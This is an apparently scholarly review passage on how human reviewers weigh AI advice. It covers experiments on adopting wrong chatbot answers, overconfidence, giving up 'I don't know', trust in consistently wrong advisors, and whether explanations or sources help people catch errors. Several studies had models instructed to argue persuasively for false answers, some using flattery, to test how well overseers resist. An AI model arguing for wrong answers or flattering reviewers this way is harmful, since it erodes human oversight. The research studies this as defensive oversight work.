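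Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed Logg and colleagues' data and found that both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised between the advice and their own estimate did not move further toward an algorithm's advice than toward a person's. This is more worrying for oversight than a general increase in the weight given to algorithmic advice, because someone who adopts a figure outright keeps none of their own estimate as a safeguard.

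*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* provides more recent evidence from a forecasting experiment. As part of a university course, 69 participants played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a grant program. They received advice labeled as coming from the city's enterprise AI, an outside personal AI assistant, or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

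The ranking of the three advisors depends on how the researchers calculated the weight people gave to advice. When they fitted a single weight to all the rounds with a given advisor, they got 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. When they averaged each person's weights and then averaged across people, they got 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. The first method counts a round more heavily when the advice is far from the participant's forecast. For example, if someone gives a weight of 0.2 to advice 10 units away and 0.7 to advice 100 units away, the plain average is 0.45 but the fitted weight is about 0.70.

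The gap between the two sets of figures suggests that participants moved a larger share of the way toward advice that was further from their first forecast, perhaps because a large distance often meant that the forecast was poor. The more knowledgeable participants in Yaniv's studies instead gave distant advice less weight. None of the differences between advisors in the second set was statistically significant, and each advisor appeared with different tasks, in a fixed order, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that people prefer advice from either humans or machines.

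In one experiment, people often went without advice when getting it took effort. In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see a personal AI's forecast. They got it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 20% when it had ten and they had eight seconds to type it. In many of the rounds where they didn't get the forecast, they had tried to type the code, but 20 of the 69 participants never got it in any of the ten rounds that required a code. Experiments that display advice automatically may therefore overstate its influence in workplaces where people have to open a separate panel to read it.

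### Pension advice with and without reasons

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested whether a written rationale changes how far people follow an AI. In 2024 they asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on the simulated returns. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random: an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, both produced from the same product data. Half the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. All could then revise their allocation.

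Choi and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive cautious or aggressive portfolio advice, so they could separate the advice's influence from changes people would have made anyway. They scored each portfolio on a scale from the cautious recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The gap between the two groups would have been 1 if everyone had followed the advice exactly and 0 if everyone had ignored it. The actual gap was 0.37. About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. The aggressive advice raised both expected returns and risk, but did not detectably change the expected return for the risk taken.

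The gap was 0.41 with a rationale and 0.32 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The margin of error runs from a small decrease to an increase of about 0.22, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. The rationale described only in general terms how the portfolio balanced higher returns against stability, and participants already had the figures for every product, so it gave them little reason to change their minds. A long reasoning trace that cites new facts might have a larger effect.

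The study also examined overconfidence. About 27% of participants said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others, although they revised their portfolios just as much. Choi and colleagues asked about this after the decision, so some people may have rated their portfolio highly because they had already decided to keep most of it.

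Pension choices have no single correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a rationale helps people tell good advice from bad. A stable average weight also doesn't mean that people used the advice well, because someone who gives every recommendation a weight of about 0.4 will rely too much on poor ones and too little on good ones. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, using a weight that changed only slightly with how informative each forecast was.

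### From estimates to choices

The assessor can move part of the way toward an AI's figure, but the forensic analyst has to approve or reject a match. Bailey and colleagues didn't include yes-or-no choices like the analyst's in their meta-analysis, and the numbers don't carry over directly. An average weight of 0.37 doesn't mean that people would switch to the AI's answer in 37% of disagreements.

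Probabilities can connect the two kinds of task. Suppose the analyst thinks a match has a 30% chance of being right, the software's confidence is 90%, and she approves anything above 50%. If she gives the software's confidence a weight of 0.37, she moves to 52% and approves the match, but with a weight of 0.30 she moves only to 48% and rejects it. If she had started at 10%, a weight of 0.37 would have moved her only to 40%, and she would have rejected the match. How often she switches therefore depends on her initial opinions and her threshold as well as on the weight.

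The same weight on advice also has different consequences for numerical estimates and yes-or-no decisions. An assessor whose estimate is too low can gain by moving partway toward an AI estimate that is too high, because the errors partly cancel. If the AI is badly wrong, moving only partway limits the damage. An analyst who must approve or reject a match can't compromise, so if she follows the software when it is wrong, she makes the same mistake, however reluctantly she agreed.

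Comparisons within an experiment carry over better than the numbers themselves. If a label or an explanation makes people move further toward an AI's estimates, we can reasonably expect it to make them accept more of its answers too, though this would need testing. People also prefer their own view in both kinds of task, since those in Berger and colleagues' data kept their own answer in most disagreements. But those people, like the students dating the Suez Canal, had formed an opinion before they saw the advice. A reviewer who has not formed an opinion first has no estimate of her own to stay close to, so egocentric discounting may do little to stop her from accepting a wrong answer.

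## When do people adopt an AI's wrong answer, and do they learn from it?

Reviewers often see an AI's answer and an argument for it before they form their own opinion. Three sets of experiments from 2026 matched these conditions more closely than most advice experiments do. They gave people wrong answers from language models, and in many of the experiments people adopted most of those answers. People grew warier of a consistently wrong model only if someone told them the correct answers.

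### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tests whether people check their first thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles, selected at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short rationale.

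In the first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, so these averages understate the effect of consulting it. Assuming the chatbot had no effect when left closed, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people opened it, and a correct answer raised it by about 46.

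People who opened the chat submitted its answer 93% of the time when it was correct and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of these people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, and count every adopted wrong answer as an instance. That would include someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed. The experiment shows that wrong answers changed what people submitted, but it doesn't show how much they thought before submitting.

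Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Relying on the chatbot may have been reasonable. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over its correct and wrong answers, slightly more than people without it. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, access would help on average once the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational". This defense applies less to an overseer, whose job is to catch wrong answers, because access made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

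### Time pressure, money and feedback

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who opened the chat adopted 80% of its correct answers and 75% of its wrong ones when they had no time limit, and 67% and 72% when they had one. The limit may have made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but the change could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

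In a third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. When they opened the chat, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other half. They also adopted slightly more of its correct answers (92% compared with 88%). The main change was better discrimination (d′ was 1.22 with money and feedback and 0.31 without), while the general readiness to accept answers dropped only a little (c was −0.81 with them and −1.00 without). Such an improvement is easier with puzzles that people can check with a little arithmetic. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

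Wrong answers still made people much less accurate. People given money and feedback solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot but only 46% when it gave a wrong answer. For the others, the figures were 42% and 31%. Money and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but nothing suggests that they made the drop smaller. The exact size of each drop is uncertain because the unaided figures come from a single puzzle per person.

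Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more vulnerable to its mistakes, and people who scored higher on an intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less vulnerable. The experiments used only short logic puzzles. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw as calling them a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a full account of how people use AI in everyday life.

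### Giving up "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't judge an output can say that she doesn't know and pass the case to someone else instead of approving or rejecting it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

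In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the experiment with 843 people, in which those playing for money saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question.

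| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI, no money | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, money | 16% | 76% | 8% |

With no money at stake, access to the AI lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 11%. People must therefore have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it. Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right.

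In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does for many reviewers. People who saw it declined to answer only 1% of the questions when no money was involved and 7% when it was, compared with 35% and 39% for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when a fluent answer is available. Their confidence data also fit a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold but stopped saying "I don't know" because they believed they knew the answer. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. If the simpler explanation is right, encouraging reviewers to admit uncertainty would do little good, because the reviewers who most needed to do so wouldn't feel uncertain.

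### What always-wrong advice can show

When an AI is usually right, following it is often sensible, so it is hard to say how much of people's reliance is a mistake. Giving people only wrong advice removes this difficulty, because everyone who adopts it makes an error. But calculating discrimination requires the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong advice, and this design measures only the second. So the film experiments can't show whether people would have accepted correct advice more readily, or whether access to an ordinary chatbot does more harm than good.

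Whether it is sensible to rely on a tool depends on what people have reason to believe about it. So the model's unreliability doesn't rule out sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that it does. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and nobody told them how they were doing. Many would have had good experiences with chatbots. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right.

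The experiments are better evidence about a narrower situation, in which an AI is given questions it can't answer and nothing on the screen warns the user. Overseers face this situation whenever a system that is reliable on routine cases gets an unusual one.

### Learning from an advisor's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied the effect of feedback separately from money. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for the answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or, for some participants,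 right half the time. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer in that conversation.

| Participant's own answer | Form of advice | Feedback | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly held | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Weakly held | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
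| Confident and correct | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Confident and correct | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Confident and correct | One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The results for weakly held answers come from two experiments with 123 and 128 students. The rest come from a third with 420, which assigned feedback at random. Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, people relied much less on the AI that had always been wrong. Even so, 61% of those with weakly held answers adopted its fifth answer, though the researchers estimate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance.

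Feedback could also make people more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In the third experiment, the AI's last answer was always false, and participants were on average 95% confident in their own correct one. Among those who had seen feedback confirm four earlier AI answers, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same AI but no feedback. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is "lost rather than gained", partly because a good record didn't significantly raise reliance above its starting level in their fourth experiment. But the gap between 67% and 38% suggests that people can also gain trust, at least in an AI that contradicts something they feel sure of.

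Participants noticed some of the AI's errors but did not rely on it less. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, they rated the always-wrong AI as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback resisted about half of the false answers that contradicted their own, but they trusted the AI no less in the fifth. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

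Participants also couldn't tell error from deception. In the first experiment, those who had seen the always-wrong AI fail repeatedly thought it about equally likely that it was mistaken and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The right response depends on which is true, because an AI that makes honest mistakes is probably safest to trust on easy questions, while one that is trying to mislead could do so on any question.

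Earlier research was more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people could learn how good an advisor was without feedback when the advice was a numerical estimate with a range. An absurd estimate or a very wide range suggests that the advisor knows little. A choice between two answers offers fewer clues, and a language model can explain away an answer that looks implausible. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned from whether advisors confidently agreed with them. This works if people are usually right themselves, but the researchers in the newer experiments chose questions that participants got wrong about half the time. Reviewers who know their field well may therefore learn more without feedback than these students did.

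### Human advisors and the pull of the truth

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The 263 decision-makers all received feedback, and each was advised by either the AI or another participant. Both kinds of advisor had to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, the decision-maker's final answer matched the advisor's 83% of the time with the AI and 65% of the time with a human. When the two disagreed in the first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, the AI won 83% of the time and humans won 50%. In the last round, an AI that had always been right won 90% of the time, and one that had been right half the time won 55%. Human advisors with the same records won 51% and 45% of the time.

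This isn't good evidence that people prefer machines. The human advisors were ordinary participants who often knew no more than the people they advised, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for a true answer, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. A knowledgeable colleague might have been as persuasive as GPT-5.

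False answers should be harder to defend than true ones, which would give reviewers some protection. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the conversations in which the AI's record was unrelated to whether it was arguing for the truth. When the AI disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false. This advantage for true answers was only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. The advantage didn't appear with one-line hints, so conversation may help to expose a false position. In the fourth experiment, human advisors won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the AI won 78% and 63% of the time. The advantage for true answers was larger with human advisors, but not significantly so.

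Confident people were harder to mislead when they were right, but 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the AI. The AI was more likely to win when its opening message included flattery, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

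### Why people didn't stay close to their own answers

These results roughly match the older finding that people move only about 39% of the way toward advice, though the two seem to conflict. The confidence ratings in Jones and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison. Suppose −100 means certainty in one's own answer, 100 means certainty in the AI's, and the AI counts as fully certain. People who were confidently right, talked to the AI and got no feedback started at about −95 and moved 70 to 84 points on average, which is 36% to 43% of the possible 195.

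Yet 38% to 48% of them switched to a false answer. People choosing between two answers can't settle on one in between. If everyone had moved by the average amount, nobody would have crossed the midpoint, so some people must have hardly moved while others changed their minds.

The strength of people's prior opinions mattered even more. In the second experiment, participants discussed answers they held weakly. They started at about −23 and moved about 90 points, a weight of 0.73. In the puzzle and film experiments, nobody asked people for their own answer before the AI's was available, so many may have had no opinion.

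The arguments mattered too. When the AI argued against confident, correct answers, people adopted its answer 42% of the time after a conversation but only 17% after a one-line hint. The weight was about 0.40 for conversations and 0.21 for hints, and in this experiment all the extra weight was on false answers. This fits Yaniv's theory that people discount advice partly because they can't see the reasons for it, although a conversation also includes flattery, repetition and the chance to reply to objections.

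### When the truth arrives late or never

Few reviewers get feedback as prompt and clear as these participants did. Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback may come late, depend on many other causes or never come at all. Suppose the forensic analyst reviews 400 matches a year, 5% of them are wrong, and she approves 80% of those. If one in ten of these mistakes is ever discovered, she will hear about one or two a year, perhaps long after she has forgotten the AI's argument. The participants who became warier had seen four errors in a row and learned of each within minutes.

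Even complete and immediate feedback would not solve her problem. She would learn that the software is right 95% of the time, which is useful, but she would also find its remaining wrong matches more persuasive. The same thing happened to the people who abandoned correct answers because they disagreed with an AI that had been right every time until then.

An organization therefore can't assume that experienced reviewers have learned when to distrust an AI. Years of approvals without complaints could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody discovered its mistakes. It is also little reassurance that reviewers rarely mark a case as uncertain, since people in the film experiments almost never declined to answer when nearly all the advice was wrong.

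## Do explanations help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

Reviewers who seldom learn how their cases turned out need another way to spot an AI's mistakes, such as looking for bad reasoning in its explanations. In most experiments, however, explanations have made people more willing to accept an AI's answers without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations have helped mainly where they made an answer quick to check.

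### Why the early evidence looked good

For years, the apparent evidence that explanations improve decisions came from experiments in which people did better with an AI that explained its recommendations than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate on its own than people were with or without its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. Participants would have scored higher just by following the AI's recommendations more often, even if the explanations had taught them nothing about when it was wrong.

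Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was only about as accurate as they were. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument about the logic question.

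On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Those who also saw why the AI had chosen its answer scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks, not even explanations written by a human expert. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

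Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the answer and its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's errors and become wary of it. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI's help, only 2% described using the explanations to test the AI for the logic questions, compared with 17% for the reviews.

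### Explanations that readers can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a path leads to the exit, a person has to trust the report or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science similarly take very long to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check.

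Most explanations in the research are less useful. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence may be what led the AI to its answer, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the review is scathing, so it barely helps the reader check the answer. Highlighting works much better if the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "Ulm" in a trustworthy biography, because that settles the question.

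Sometimes checking an explanation can confirm that an answer is right but can't show that it is wrong. A proposed path through a maze may cross a wall even though another path reaches the exit. Likewise, a forensic match may be right even if the argument for it is flawed. The analyst then has to examine the case herself, and her accuracy depends on her own skill. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let people recognize every right answer. With its help, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

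On this account, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, as long as the reader can check the argument. It may matter more to someone who wants to predict how the AI will do on future cases.

To support their account, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. People with the AI also outperformed both in three of the other 24, but in those three they did so even without the explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published, so the results may have influenced their judgments.

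### When checking is worth the effort

Being able to check an answer doesn't mean that anyone will. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the idea is that checking pays when

P(AI is wrong) × P(check reveals the mistake) × value of catching it > cost of checking

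Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, using mazes with four possible exits. In nearly all cases, the AI chose the right exit for 80% of the mazes a participant saw. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit as an explanation. The path ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and laborious to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted wrong answers less often.

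The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path, but people who read them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation, presumably because tracing the words onto the maze took too much work. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

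These explanations were unusually good because the explanation for every wrong answer contained a flaw anyone could see. A language model can generate an explanation for a wrong answer without including an error as obvious as a path through a wall.

The time it takes to catch a mistake also depends on how rare mistakes are. Suppose one in 20 of the forensic software's matches is wrong, and a check reveals four in five of the wrong ones. The analyst will catch one mistake per 25 checks on average. If each check takes 12 minutes, catching a mistake takes five hours. If the explanation links to the relevant passages and cuts a check to two minutes, it takes 50 minutes. But if the software improves until only one match in 100 is wrong, she needs 125 checks to catch a mistake, which takes more than four hours even at two minutes each. Reviewers therefore have less reason to check a more accurate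 AI, unless its explanations also become easier to check or its remaining mistakes are more serious.

### Explanations with little to check

People may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a prototype that recommended food to 30 people. One group saw no explanation, another saw a real one, and a third saw a "placebic" explanation, which looks like a justification but conveys no information. People trusted the system about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones.

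The groups were small, and trust isn't the same as reliance. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, found a different pattern in people's behavior when they judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect how it worked than when it gave none. Participants mostly went with their own intuitions, so strong opinions may offer some protection against such explanations.

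Language models can also make an explanation more forceful without adding evidence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. Some participants saw only these, while the rest also read GPT-4o's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

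People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but reliance leveled off or fell when the wording was extremely persuasive. Readers may have found the exaggeration unconvincing, and they also took longer to decide. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

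Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy, but neither happened as they predicted. Neutral explanations had the clearest effect on reliance, which is still a concern for overseers because a reviewer on guard against pushy language would scrutinize those least.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with links to sources, which give readers an independent way to check. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with three links, or with both the paragraph and the links. ChatGPT wrote the paragraphs, and the links led to real, relevant pages.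 The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, along with discrimination and acceptance bias calculated from these averages.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
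| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When people had both, they accepted wrong answers more often than with sources alone.

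Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who clicked still went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may also have been more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, which would be a problem if an AI cited irrelevant or invented ones.

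Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is a share of about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, which ChatGPT had produced by chance, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

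### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The best recent evidence in favor of explanations comes from *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on two very different tasks. One was a set of visual puzzles, where the solver chooses from eight options the missing panel in a nine-panel grid that follows hidden rules. The other was a set of LSAT questions with four options each.

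In the first experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles and could change their answers after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected another model's answer. When people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence hardly changed (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). After the explanation, they were more confident (3.81) but no more accurate (48.8%). Explanations did not seem to help more when the AI was wrong, though the experiment was too small to rule this out.

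In the second experiment, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, attempted harder visual puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles each person saw. People working alone solved 24.6%, those who saw the AI's answer solved 53.5%, and those who also read an explanation by Claude solved 57.0%. People who saw the probability a model gave each option solved 60.5%, about the same as the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the score would have been 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than ten percentage points and left the rest to people.

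*The Persuasion Paradox* also measured error recovery, which is how often people chose the correct answer when the AI was wrong. Recovery was 16.2% with Claude's explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The explanations may have hidden the AI's mistakes, but the groups saw different puzzles and answers from different models, so one group may just have had easier mistakes to correct. The paper reports that the difference is highly significant, but it gives the same test statistic for accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

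The LSAT experiment gave a very different result. Four groups of 20 people each answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six.

| | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

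People who read ChatGPT's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. About two-thirds of their 24-point advantage over people who saw the answer alone came from accepting more right answers, and the rest came from correcting more wrong ones (38 of 80, compared with 22 of 80). The groups were small, so the size of the advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. For this experiment, too, the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy.

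Cohen and colleagues think the task explains the contrast, because a verbal explanation suits a verbal argument, whereas readers of the visual puzzles had to translate sentences back into shapes and positions. But the explanations also differed. Claude was prompted to give the logic behind the best choice, while ChatGPT was prompted to comment on every option. Participants saw ChatGPT's output unedited, so they could probably compare the options instead of reading a case for one. The experts' explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had written arguments for wrong options as well as right ones. ChatGPT may have done better than the experts partly because its comments weren't written to defend a wrong answer.

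### How well verifiability explains the results

Fok and Weld's account fits many of these results. Nobody can verify from a table of facts whether a student passed a course, and the explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment didn't improve accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources, which do allow some verification, helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, while explanations alone mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's answers.

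Fok and Weld classified Bansal and colleagues' explanations of LSAT questions as ones that don't allow verification, but ChatGPT's explanations of the same kind of question produced a large improvement. One of Fok and Weld's conjectures may resolve this conflict. They imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. Drawing the path to one exit wouldn't help much, because the reader would still have to find the other two, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. An LSAT question also asks for the best of several options. A good argument for one option doesn't show that it is better than the others, but comments on all four might let the reader see which is strongest. Testing this would require comparing explanations by the same model that cover one option with explanations that cover all of them.

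In the visual puzzles, explanations brought no clear gain in accuracy, even though a reader could check a stated rule, such as "each row adds one shape", against the panels. This suggests that being checkable isn't enough to make an explanation useful. The effort of checking, which Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasize, may explain why. Matching sentences to panels is laborious, much like tracing written directions through a maze.

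The effort of checking doesn't fully explain why people accept wrong answers either. To reject Theta's claim about Brazil, a reader only had to notice that 213 million is about half of 430 million, but people still accepted most of the answers that contained such contradictions. Someone who isn't looking for an error can miss it even when finding it would take seconds. The blue path in the maze removed the need to look for errors, which may be why nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

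The account could also become circular if researchers call an explanation verifiable because it helped reviewers. To avoid this, they could first give explanations to careful readers and measure how long each check takes and how often it leads to the right verdict. They could then use those measurements to predict which explanations will help ordinary reviewers. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to such a test by making the same path easier or harder to check.

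For some decisions, no explanation can make the answer verifiable. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant can't check an AI's prediction of what the defendant will do next year, however clearly the AI explains it. At most, an explanation can expose a gross flaw in the AI's reasoning. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to reject its argument, but she still has to find out whether the patient has cancer.

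## How does an AI's stated confidence change reliance on it?

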